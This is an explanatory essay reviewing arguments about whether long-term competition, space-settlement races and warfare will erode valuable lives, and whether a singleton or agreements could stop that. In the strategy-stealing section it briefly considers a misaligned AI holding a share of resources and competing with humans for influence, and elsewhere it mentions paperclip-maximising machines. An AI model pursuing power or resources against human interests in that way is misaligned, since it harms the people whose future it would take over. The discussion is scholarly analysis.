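Bostrom doubts that competition would preserve displays worth having. Many animal displays evolved to attract mates, which would be pointless for beings that reproduced by copying themselves. There may also be easier ways to prove a claim. Banks check a borrower's accounts instead of judging his wealth by his watch, and future auditors might be able to inspect a mind directly. The displays that did survive might not be valuable. Bostrom says that future signals might resemble the song of a nightingale or the croak of a toad. Among humans,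 Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America competed by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth, and street gangs compete through violence.

Those who keep consciousness and a love of life, whom Bostrom calls "eudaemonic agents", could lose in two senses. They might lose their resources and die out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or they might survive in the same numbers while the rest of the population grew, so that their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero.

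The second outcome seems much less terrible. Suppose eudaemonic people kept the solar system and other kinds of agents took the rest of the Galaxy. The eudaemonic people could each live as well as ever, though together they would own only about one star in 100 billion. Bostrom still considers this a disaster, because the others would use up resources that could have supported an enormous number of good lives. Someone who mainly wanted a safe and pleasant home for their descendants could reasonably disagree, provided the home really was safe. Bostrom thinks much more powerful neighbours might take it.

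Eudaemonic agents wouldn't necessarily die out, even if everyone were competing for the same resources, because intelligent agents, unlike plants, can form alliances. Bostrom suggests that some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side in return for permanent protection. But he also thinks that a society that expected to be outcompeted might give up its holidays and poetry in advance. The change could then happen within a generation, without slow replacement.

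### The present as a brief interlude

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argues that we live in an unusually free period, which will end. In his view, most people before us lived close to subsistence, and so will most people after us. People that poor can't sustain many beliefs or habits that make them less successful. People in rich countries can, because their wealth protects them from the consequences. For example, they can spend heavily on education that doesn't make them more productive, or have far fewer children than they could support.

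Hanson expects poverty to return because average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. If average income doubled every century for a million years, it would increase by a factor of about $10^{3000}$, but the Galaxy has only about $10^{70}$ atoms, so income growth must end. Groups that like large families will then keep growing, unless somebody stops them, until most people are near subsistence again. Hanson still expects them to be basically happy.

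Incomes could stop rising while they were still high, so an end to income growth doesn't by itself imply poverty. Poverty would return only if some groups kept having large families, reliably passed on the habit and were free to have as many children as they wanted. One reader of the essay doubted that they would have this freedom, and expected whoever was in charge to restrict reproduction where it caused them problems.

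Assadi adds that technology may have been changing too fast for selection to keep up. An institution that gave its users an extra percentage point of growth a year would need about 460 years to go from 1 per cent of the total to half. In the past 460 years, people have gone from sailing ships to spacecraft, and what counts as an advantage has changed several times. This may be why some practices that seem disadvantageous are so common. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. If technology stopped changing, selection would have plenty of time to remove such practices.

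Fifteen years later, in *dreamtime drift*, Hanson wrote that he had noticed the loss of cultural variety and the weakening of selection, but had thought too little about how their effects might build up within our own period. He had also not considered how hard and painful it might be to return to behaviour that suits the world people live in. A culture under little pressure can drift into habits that threaten its survival, so the period of freedom might end in decline before any expansionist rival appeared.

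### Does selection favour patience?

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued, more hopefully, that over very long periods selection mainly favours patience. People who care what happens in 1,000 years will save for that time, build institutions that last and try to raise heirs who share their aims, while people who care only about their own lives will use up what they have. Those who care about the distant future should therefore end up with most of the influence over it.

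Small differences in patience can have large effects. Suppose two families start with the same fortune and earn 2 per cent a year. One reinvests all its income, and the other reinvests nine tenths and spends the rest. If returns compound continuously, the first family would be $e^{0.002 \times 1000}$, or about 7.4, times as rich as the second after 1,000 years, and nearly 500 million times as rich after 10,000 years.

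Christiano also rejected the idea that selection always favours selfishness. One person may want to fill the universe with happy people and another with copies of himself, but both have reason to survive, gather resources and defend them first. Animals can't plan like this, so they evolved direct desires for food, safety and offspring. Humans can plan, but they can't pass their values on intact to their children. Christiano thought that if future beings could do both, selection would no longer favour selfish aims over generous ones. This is close to what he later called the strategy-stealing assumption. He was optimistic because he thought people's wishes for the distant future were already mostly altruistic.

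Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses the replicator equation to test this argument, and objects that fanatics can be patient too. Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists have all had long-term visions of how the world should be. In one example, patient altruists start as 1 per cent of the population and fanatics as 0.2 per cent. The altruists spread at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 1.8 and everyone else at 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20 per cent, then falls as the fanatics take over.

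Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster forever. Fanatics do best in times of fear and upheaval, when a simple creed and a strong group identity attract people. In another of Crawford's examples, ten fanatical groups take turns growing very fast and shrink the rest of the time, while the altruists grow steadily. One of the fanatical groups is always growing faster than the altruists, but the altruists outgrow them all in the long run because their average growth rate is higher. A long-lived civilisation might therefore favour movements that grow steadily over those that grow in bursts, unless a fanatical group used its brief period of strength to seize permanent control.

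Altruists may also be too cautious to use the influence they have. Someone who worries about the distant future has reason to avoid drastic steps, because the consequences could be terrible and her own values might be mistaken. People who care only about the near future may not hesitate, and their decisions can still have effects that last for centuries. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

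MacAskill and Moorhouse, in an essay for Forethought, accept that free choices about saving and having children might favour altruists in the long run. But they point out that selfish people can be patient too, since someone who hopes to live for a million years has a selfish reason to save. Patient people may also sincerely believe in a mistaken ideology. It might even be morally right to give the distant future less weight, in which case selection would favour people who give it too much.

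They add that patient altruists may take too long to gain most of the wealth. Suppose altruists begin with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows 0.2 percentage points a year faster than everybody else's. They would own half of all wealth after about 2,300 years. But if people permanently divided up the galaxies after 500 years, the altruists would own less than 3 per cent of all wealth by then.

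Even with unlimited time, patient altruists would not take over if the returns to saving disappeared. Crawford gives a proof that they eventually become the whole population if they always spread faster than impatient people and there is nobody else. The proof also needs their advantage in growth rate not to fade away. Suppose the two families' returns started at 2 per cent and halved every century as growth slowed. The family that reinvested everything would end up only about a third richer than the other, however long it waited.

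Hanson expects our descendants to take longer views, but he thinks this will leave them less free to pursue what they want. In *Long Views Are Competitive* he observes that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours doesn't need to work or even eat, and can spend the day making art, while someone who cares about the next decade has to earn a living and keep her friends. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but may not survive several decades. Hanson complains that people who claim to care about the distant future mostly debate what they want and pay little attention to competition.

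His point also raises a problem for Christiano's argument. A patient altruist saves now to do more good later. But if the competition never ends, then whenever she starts spending on good lives, she falls behind anyone who keeps saving. Such competition would therefore favour those who never spent anything on what they valued, or who valued nothing except growth.

### What a fully competitive world would contain

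If competition continued without limit, some things that people value might survive because they were useful. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that even beings interested only in power and growth would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit intelligent rivals, so they would not be mindless. Intelligence and knowledge would therefore very probably survive. Curiosity might not, because Hanson expects our distant descendants to already know nearly everything worth knowing.

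Things that survive because they are useful tend to survive only in the amounts that are useful. An employer who cares only about output still gives her staff some time off, because exhausted people make mistakes, but she has no reason to give them more than output requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because he finds it useful to be well read. Alice will end up with far more books. A competitive world might contain a fair amount of knowledge, friendship or joy, but much less than a world whose inhabitants wanted these for their own sake.

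Consciousness is the most important uncertainty, because without it nobody would enjoy anything else that survived. Carlsmith suggests that any mind able to understand itself and the world might have to be conscious. If so, a competitive world would be full of conscious beings. But if unconscious processes could do everything consciousness does with fewer resources, selection would tend to remove it, as it removed whales' hind legs. Consciousness evolved under competition at least once, so it was probably useful to our ancestors or came with something that was. That happened in brains made of neurons, though, and other kinds of mind might work differently.

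If the inhabitants were conscious, they might or might not be happy. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists considerations on both sides. Employers would probably copy people who liked working, and uploads would not suffer physical injuries. Happiness would spread if it made them work harder. But employers might also find it convenient to copy a worker for one task and then switch the copy off. Assadi mentions greater joy in work and greater fear of underperforming as possible results of competition between digital minds. Whichever made them more productive would become more common, and there is no obvious reason to expect joy to do so more than fear.

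Cooperation would almost certainly survive in some form, since teams can do things that individuals can't, but it might still exclude outsiders and anyone too weak to retaliate. Some people also hope that beauty would survive, because well-designed things, such as a running gazelle, tend to be beautiful. Carlsmith is unconvinced, since missiles and factories are well designed too.

Competition over long periods might at least preserve some variety, because it doesn't always produce a single winner that fills the universe with copies of itself. Male side-blotched lizards in California, for example, come in three types. Aggressive males with large territories take mates from males that guard a single female. The guards keep out males that sneak in disguised as females, but the sneaks succeed against the aggressive males, whose territories are too large to watch. Each type spreads when the type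 it beats is common, so none of them wins permanently. Many strategies could coexist like this across a galaxy and keep changing in response to one another.

Carlsmith compares such a future to nature today. Hundreds of millions of years of competition among wild animals have produced birdsong, devoted parents and a great variety of forms, but also wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive and many species in which nearly all the offspring die soon after they hatch.

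## The race for space and whether good values can keep up

Competition matters more in space because nearly all of space is still unclaimed. Stars and galaxies that go to whoever arrives first are a cosmic commons, and settlers who stop to build other things they value, such as concert halls, may lose the next star to faster rivals. Agents who only ever expand could then control most of the universe.

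### Hanson's model of the frontier

In 1998 Hanson worked out how such a race might go. In his model, colonies grow at "oases", such as stars, and then launch "seeds" to found new colonies. The first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star against rivals travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that all oases are alike, and that colonies have different aims and are free to act on them. The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next generation's oases is

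$$G = \frac{R(T - x/v)}{C(v,h)\,A(b(v,h)\,x)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the distance a seed flies, $v$ is its speed and $h$ is its hardness, or ability to survive the flight.
- $T$ is the time from one generation's landing to the next, so $T - x/v$ is how long a colony grows before launching.
- $R$ is the resources the colony has by then, after paying for its launching equipment.
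- $C$ is the cost of each seed.
- $A$ is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive, on average.
- $b$ measures how quickly the flight destroys seeds of that speed and hardness.

Suppose a colony grows for 900 years and then launches 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light, and one survives the 50-light-year flight. Then $G = 1{,}000/1{,}000 = 1$. The flight takes 100 years, so growth and flight together take 1,000 years. The frontier therefore advances 50 light years every 1,000 years, or at 5 per cent of the speed of light.

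Suppose that frontier colonies could deliver two seeds each. Some of them could launch earlier, with half as many seeds, and still replace themselves while pulling ahead of the rest. Selection therefore favours colonies that give up surplus seeds for speed, and those that stay at the frontier have the highest average speed of advance, $x/T$, that still keeps $G$ at 1 or more. This leads to Hanson's first result, that at a stable frontier, on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. Even colonists who advanced just one per cent faster than their rivals would be about 1,000 light years ahead after crossing the Galaxy.

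Frontier colonists would devote a lot of resources to making their seeds tougher. If dangers are spread evenly along the route and one plain seed in a trillion survives, doubling a seed's hardness has the same effect as halving the distance. That raises the odds of survival to one in a million, and doubling the hardness again raises them to one in a thousand. Colonists would also wait to launch until their colony's growth had started to slow, and they would have unlimited patience for investments whose returns kept pace with the advancing wave of colonisation. The patience that Christiano hoped would favour altruists could therefore be just as common among agents who cared only about the race.

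Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier. Many oases there would already be taken, so a colony could expect to found only $GQ$ new colonies, where $Q$ is the chance that a seed finds its target free. Hanson calculates that later generations would stay longer at each oasis and try poorer ones, but would not accept growth below a certain rate. If they kept their ancestors' aims, they would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A sapling like Earth might survive by chance in a large, quiet region.

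Slower waves of settlers might follow and use what the first wave left. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 per cent of the first one's speed, would at any moment have reached about half as much space ($0.79^3 \approx 0.49$). Hanson admits he has not modelled these later waves properly, and he also leaves out cooperation between colonies and gradual changes in what colonists want.

### Racing first and building later

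Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, argued in 2012 that a civilisation would lose almost nothing in this race by having good values. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, the "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the "Locusts", who want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand as fast as the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies, and start building afterwards. If the two sides split the universe evenly and wasted none of it, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

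The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry extra instructions about what to do after the race. But any probe needs an enormous store of technical and astronomical data, and Shulman guessed that the instructions would add only about one part in a billion to it. Since the data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four light days. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would affect the race far more.

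Such a small lag would matter only in a much longer race. Over a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light years behind and the Locusts would surround them. But because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable, so selection at the frontier can act only within that distance.

Shulman also thought that digital probes would keep their values better than animals keep their genes, because the probes can store several copies of their instructions and compare them. If each of three copies has a one in a million chance of an error in a given place, the chance that at least two have errors there is about three in a trillion. This protects against accidental changes but not deliberate ones, and intelligent settlers might decide to change their aims after thinking about them for thousands of years.

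Hanson accepted Shulman's main point that people who controlled a large share of the first wave could keep a large share of whatever survived. But he said they would have to race as hard as everyone else and use their oases only when these had fallen too far behind to affect the race, which he thought would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

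Hanson had already allowed for something similar in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a chapter on how our descendants might live in a million years. If a few colonists stay behind when the rest leave an oasis, they use only a tiny share of its resources, so selection against staying is weak. Those who stay could develop the oasis, resettle empty ones nearby and defend them against invaders. What fills most of space would then depend on who chose to stay, and Hanson thought selection would have little effect on their character. He gave the chapter's assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

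### How much a fast settler has to burn

Keeping up with the Locusts gains little if the race uses up most of the resources at stake. Shulman expected Locusts behind the frontier to go to extremes, such as taking apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up. The Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed at first, but stop when few unclaimed galaxies were left, because burning the last ones would gain them nothing.

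Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated how much fuel fast settlement needs. Suppose a group puts a fraction $f$ of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. If the conversion is perfect, their speed is

$$v = c\sqrt{1 - f^2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light.

| Share of the mass that goes into probes | Speed, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% |
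| 10% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 99.995% |

Speeding up a probe from 99.5 to 99.995 per cent of light speed takes ten times as much mass but makes the probe only half a per cent faster. Faster probes are also harder to stop. A probe that brakes with a perfect rocket needs a starting mass of 3.7 times its payload at 87 per cent of light speed, and about 20 times at 99.5 per cent. At these speeds a grain of dust can hit with the energy of a bomb, and the thin gas between the stars acts as a beam of radiation. At about 99.7 per cent of light speed, the gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron, though a long, thin probe could go faster.

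If such problems set a practical speed limit, extra fuel soon stops helping. Sandberg calculated that the mass of a single solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of light speed. He concluded that even very fast expansion would use only a small share of the resources it reached.

Sandberg and Hanson differ partly about how far a probe can fly without stopping. Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably travel a million light years in one flight. If settlers moved 50 light years at a time, crossing a billion light years would take 20 million generations, which would give selection plenty of time to act. Sandberg's probes could fly directly to distant galaxies, so there would be few generations. They might still stop occasionally, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the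 galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light could reach about 4 billion light years, or about 7.5 billion if it stopped every billion years to regain its original speed.

Sandberg accepts that a race could still be wasteful. Groups that had reached the speed limit might launch huge numbers of probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one would arrive slightly before its rivals, which could use up any amount of material. Distant groups could not enforce agreements not to do this.

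The blog post *Relativistic Colonization* is much more pessimistic. It describes probes that gather fuel and multiply while moving. Ordinary probes might need 50,000 years to spread through a galaxy after arriving, whereas a swarm that had multiplied on the way could reach all of it at once. The swarm could therefore claim most of the galaxy even if it left 10,000 years later. But to use matter at that speed, the swarm would have to throw much of the matter backwards, where later arrivals could hardly use it. The post concludes that uncontrolled racing would burn a large share of the reachable universe, perhaps most of it.

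A reader objected that a probe would need a great deal of energy to bring gathered matter up to its own speed, and would gain little by going faster. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy and makes a probe only 0.9 per cent faster. But on a trip of a billion light years, the faster probe would arrive 9 million years earlier, which is decisive if the first to arrive keeps everything. The amount burned depends largely on whether there is a speed that nobody can usefully exceed. If there is, both sides can reach it without burning much and Shulman is probably right; otherwise, somebody always gains by burning more.

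The two sides also need similar resources. Sandberg points out that if two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send a faster probe to every target and take everything. The poorer group might still win a few places by concentrating on them in secret. It could also collect resources nearby before setting out. In one of his examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system reaches a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. Its rival would need 361 years going directly, but could arrive in 214 by gathering fuel first. This works only because the richer group mistakenly left the nearby resources unclaimed.

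### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's plan is an example of the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining power, so they have no built-in disadvantage. The name comes from a mathematical proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could steal it.

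In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applies the idea to a world where humans control 99 per cent of resources and an artificial intelligence with other goals controls 1 per cent. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the machine. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the machine, so humans should keep 99 per cent of the total. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

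The argument is less reassuring for anyone who starts with few resources. If people with good values had only 1 per cent, everyone else could combine against them, and copying a single rival's strategy would not help. The argument also assumes that an agent's values don't limit the strategies it can use. This may hold for a utilitarian and a machine built to make paperclips, which could act alike until the race was over, but many real agents also care about what happens before then.

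### Races that agreement can and cannot stop

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an agreement they could have made. Suppose two civilisations racing for 100 galaxies each burn 20 of them to go faster and end up with 30. If they had agreed to go slowly, they could have had 50 each. The utilitarian and the paperclip machine would both want this agreement, although they might find it hard to trust each other. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make promises easier to keep.

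The second problem is a contest with expansion-only agents, which he also calls "locusts". They would burn a galaxy if that got them to the next one slightly sooner, because they have no other use for it. Even the paperclip machine would be reluctant to do that. Agents who value speed for its own sake would gain nothing from an agreement to go slowly, and a civilisation that slowed down alone would lose territory to them.

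Some of these agents might be open to a bargain. One that wanted to hold as much territory as possible might accept a guaranteed share instead of risking a war. But one that wanted to consume galaxies as fast as possible would have no reason to spare any.

Carlsmith admits he has picked the kind of rival most likely to break the strategy-stealing assumption, and that no set of values is likely to match every possible rival. The competitors that arise may not include any pure expansionists. But he thinks competition pushes agents towards expansion for its own sake. A company founded to cure a disease may come to value growth in itself, and companies that do may outgrow the rest. The danger could develop gradually, among agents who started out with worthwhile goals.

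### Other ways to fall behind

Good values could also be a disadvantage against less extreme rivals. Someone who refuses to lie, steal or torture can't copy a strategy that depends on doing so. Others might trust her more and offer her better bargains, which would partly make up for this, but trust is less useful against a rival she will deal with only once. The most competitive strategy might also require tyranny or cause a lot of suffering. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith thinks this is weak evidence about which institutions would win in the long run.

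People with good values may also have dependants to protect. Biological humans need air, food and shelter, and an enemy can threaten them. A civilisation made only of robust machines could put more of its resources into weapons and ships. Shulman's plan avoids some of this difficulty because the Eudaimonians can wait until after the race to create most of the people they care about, though they would still have to protect those already alive.

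Agents who don't care what their successors want can save the time that it may take to make sure descendants keep the same values. If settlers spent one year in every 1,000 checking that each new colony shared their aims, then by the time they had crossed the Galaxy they would be about 100 light years behind rivals who made no checks. This delay is far greater than Shulman's one part in a trillion. Such checks would probably be unnecessary for simple probes with fixed instructions, but not for colonies of people who think for themselves.

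Reflection also takes time, and less cautious rivals may launch while others are still deciding what is worth doing. How much this matters depends on where the rivals start. If a civilisation thinks for 1,000 years while a rival with the same top speed sets off from the same planet, the rival will reach every destination first. If the rival starts a billion light years away, the delay moves the place where they meet by only 500 light years. Waiting can even help while technology is improving. Sandberg calculates that on a trip of a billion light years, a gain in speed of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay.

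Bad values may also spread more easily, as Moorhouse noted. But bad agents could face any of these disadvantages too. A cruel empire might have taboos that stop it from using the best weapons, or waste its resources on monuments to its rulers. Anyone who argues that good values will lose has to show that they impose greater disadvantages than their actual rivals' values do.

### Attack and defence

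Racing first and building later works only if settlers can keep what they have claimed. If attack is easier than defence, the Eudaimonians may have to put all their resources into weapons or lose their galaxies as soon as they begin to build.

One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80 per cent. Targets in space are distant and reaching them takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first can defend them with a small fraction of their resources. The reader therefore estimated that leaving agents that seek only to expand free to compete would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. The reader also raised the important counterargument that the most efficient structures may be too large to dodge an attack. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people were about this.

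The most detailed argument that space warfare favours defence is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025), which imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each side can use all the energy of its galaxy and knows that the other might attack. The essay considers three kinds of weapon.

The first is an enormous laser powered by many stars. It could deliver about $10^{35}$ watts to an area a few hundred kilometres across. Tearing Earth apart takes roughly $10^{32}$ joules, so the laser could do it in about a thousandth of a second. The beam travels at the speed of light, so it arrives without warning. But the attackers see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, a space habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second could be about 1,000 Earth–Sun distances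 from its expected position. Lasers would therefore be deadly to planets and to collectors around stars, but not to billions of small habitats on unpredictable paths.

The second weapon is a projectile moving at close to the speed of light. It can steer towards a habitat as it approaches, but the light from its launch arrives first. At 90 per cent of light speed, that would give the defenders up to about a quarter of a million years' warning. They can make it miss by blinding its sensors with a laser and pushing it slightly off course, which takes much less energy than launching it did.

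The third option is to send invasion ships, which must carry fuel to slow down on arrival. Their exhaust would point towards the target as they braked, so the defenders might see the fleet thousands of years before it arrived. It would then face an established civilisation while the fleet's own supplies were millions of light years away.

Millidge concludes that conquering a galaxy with prepared defences would probably take more resources than the attacker could gain. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their own resources instead of surrendering them, so an invader might gain nothing. Neither argument applies to an attacker who wants to destroy a civilisation out of hatred, or to stop it doing something. Young civilisations are also vulnerable. Humanity, for example, lives on one planet, and any advanced enemy could calculate where that planet will be.

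Even a successful defence could take a lot of resources. The civilisation Millidge considers safest takes its stars apart, stores their hydrogen and scatters its people among moving habitats, which is less efficient than collecting starlight. A recent essay on space governance estimates that defending a star system takes about a fifth as much energy as attacking it, but each system would still need permanent defences and constant surveillance.

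There may also be weapons that no defence can stop. Physicists have considered whether empty space could collapse into a more stable state, a process called vacuum decay. If someone could trigger it, the collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The reader who expected defence to have the advantage thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that this is possible. A small group could then threaten everyone, although nobody would gain territory this way.

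### Who gets there first

If defenders do have the advantage, the original division of space matters more, because later wars are unlikely to change it. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, draws this conclusion from Millidge's argument. He expects a mostly peaceful future in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first, and thinks a few million years of settlement could decide ownership almost permanently. Even a machine that wanted paperclips would do better to use its own galaxy than to attack the next. This future is much less violent than the dark forest, but no one could rescue those living under a cruel regime in another galaxy.

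The winner might be decided before anyone leaves for the stars. The essay on space governance describes competition in three stages, first for a planet, then for its star's energy and then for the galaxy. A small lead could matter a lot in the second stage, because solar collectors can power the mining of asteroids for materials to make more collectors, so their number grows faster and faster. The essay estimates that a rival who started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had begun with $500 million.

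Its author guesses that the first stage has about a 70 per cent chance of determining humanity's long-term course, the second about 30 per cent, and the race between stars almost none. Anyone who controlled most of the Sun's energy could stop others launching, or overtake them. One reader thought an economy growing fast enough to do this would already have given somebody control of Earth. Another doubted that anyone could build so much in secret, since most of the technology doesn't exist yet.

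Hanson's 2008 chapter also suggests that coordination is possible only for a limited time. While the home system is still growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced ships to overtake anyone who breaks its rules. Once growth slows and enough settlers with different aims are moving away fast enough, those left behind can no longer influence what happens at the frontier.

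## Can competition be stopped, and at what cost?

A civilisation that has not yet spread across space may still be able to control competition. Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government that bans practices that would otherwise win, agreements that let many powers restrain each other, and defences so good that each community can ignore its rivals.

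### Three ways out

No state has ever ruled the whole world, but political units have grown over the long run, from bands of foragers to empires and superpowers, so one might expect a world government eventually. Even if one formed and lasted a million years, it would govern for only about a thousandth of the next billion years.

Countries might give up power voluntarily. Very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning, and Assadi mentions Hanson's suggestion that national elites could merge into a global elite that gradually became a kind of government. But existing global bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it has no army. A new religion or ideology might do more. Someone in 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the Middle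 East and North Africa would probably have thought of Persia and Byzantium, and not foreseen the rise of Islam.

The other route is conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent through the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95. That looks too high, because the ratio of Britain's output to everyone else's rose about 17-fold, and the same rise would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76. Such a country might still be unable to conquer the rest, since even a poor state with nuclear weapons can deter a rich one.

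Strong agreements can work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered fishing spots. They drew lots for a starting place and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots, and they enforced the rules themselves.

Rival powers find this harder, partly because they can't easily prove how strong they are without showing an enemy where to strike. They may also be unable to trust each other's promises. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some land. They could split the land 60–40 and avoid the war. But the first country would then be stronger and might demand the rest, so the second may prefer to fight now.

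Technology might help with both problems. Better lie detectors could show whether a leader was bluffing, and countries could deposit large sums they would lose if they broke a treaty. They might also build machines together to enforce the treaty, if they could trust the machines. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write dishonest code for an imaginary arms inspection. The winning program looked harmless but could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

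Even perfect promises would not satisfy expansion-only agents, so the parties to an agreement would also have to stop anyone from creating them.

Communities with strong defences would not need to reach an agreement with each other. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because the farmers had no ships to reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies. Until then, a community would have to rely on its weapons and on distance. It would keep only what it already held while others took the unclaimed stars, and its own members could still compete with each other.

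### The chance that all three are missing

Assadi turns this into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. Let $W$ stand for a world government, $A$ for strong agreements and $D$ for strong defences. Then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \geq P(\text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } A \mid \text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } A)$$

where the vertical bar means "given". As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose each of the three chances is even. The bound is then $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or 12.5 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and let competition continue anyway. To get the bound down to 1 per cent, you would have to be about 78 per cent confident of each condition, even after assuming that the ones before it had failed.

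That assumption matters because the conditions may fail together. Countries that distrust each other too much to form a government together will probably struggle to make treaties as well. If the second chance in the example is 80 per cent instead of 50, the bound rises to 20 per cent.

The bound also depends on the premise that competition is certain to decide the future if all three conditions are missing. One reason to doubt this is that customs may change too fast for small advantages to build up. If the premise is only 50 per cent likely, the bound should be halved. Assadi also notes that the figure should be lower if humanity might die out first. A 20 per cent chance of extinction would reduce it from 12.5 per cent to 10 per cent.

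Over a million years, however, temporary control may not be enough. Suppose a world government lasts 100,000 years and then collapses, and another takes 1,000 years to form. If one type of agent grew one percentage point a year faster than the others during that gap, its size relative to them would increase about 20,000-fold. Agents of that type might already be in charge by the time the new government formed.

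### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom argues that under certain conditions a single supreme power would be the only remedy. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of Earth wouldn't count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies or aliens within reach.

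A democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. So could a moral code that told its followers to favour one another. If enough people adopted the code and could tell who followed it, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. The members of a singleton could still hold elections, run rival businesses and want different things, as people do in a liberal democracy.

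Bostrom thinks a singleton could protect the people he calls eudaemonic, who keep consciousness and a love of life. He first considers preventing their competitors from arising. Advanced beings could probably copy themselves without errors, but new types could also result from learning, growing up or combining parts of different minds. Some people today would already give up all their leisure to get ahead. Only an unchanging society that banned experiments could keep competitors from arising, and he doesn't want to live in one.

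He therefore prefers to change which kinds of agent succeed. Banning unconscious workers would waste whatever they do well, so he suggests taxing them and subsidising eudaemonic people. Suppose businesses run by unconscious programs earn 5 per cent a year and businesses run by eudaemonic people earn 4 per cent. A tax of one fifth on the programs' profits would make the two returns equal, and a higher tax would favour the people.

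People who value such lives could also pay for them voluntarily, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. Richer rivals might rob these donors or get governments to change the law. The donors' descendants might stop caring. If a million people want happy beings to exist in the distant future, each may leave it to the others to pay, because one contribution makes hardly any difference.

One country could not do this alone either. If the tax reduced its growth from 2 to 1.5 per cent a year, a rival that started out equal and had no such tax would be more than 100 times as large after 1,000 years. Selection between countries would undo what the tax had achieved within the country. A singleton has no rivals, so it could be less productive than it might be without being overtaken.

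Bostrom's conclusion applies only if uncontrolled competition would have a terrible outcome, and he sees no strong reason to assume either that it would or that it wouldn't. The conclusion is also less sweeping than it sounds, because a stable alliance of leading powers can be a singleton. Assadi's strong agreements would therefore count if they were strong and permanent enough. Strong defences would not amount to a singleton, but they are a real alternative for people content to keep what they have and let others take the rest of the universe.

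### Could control last a million years?

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that such failures are weak evidence about the far future, because technology could remove their causes. They consider an important feature of the future locked in once far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. Examples include extinction and a wave of independent colonies that makes coordination permanently impossible.

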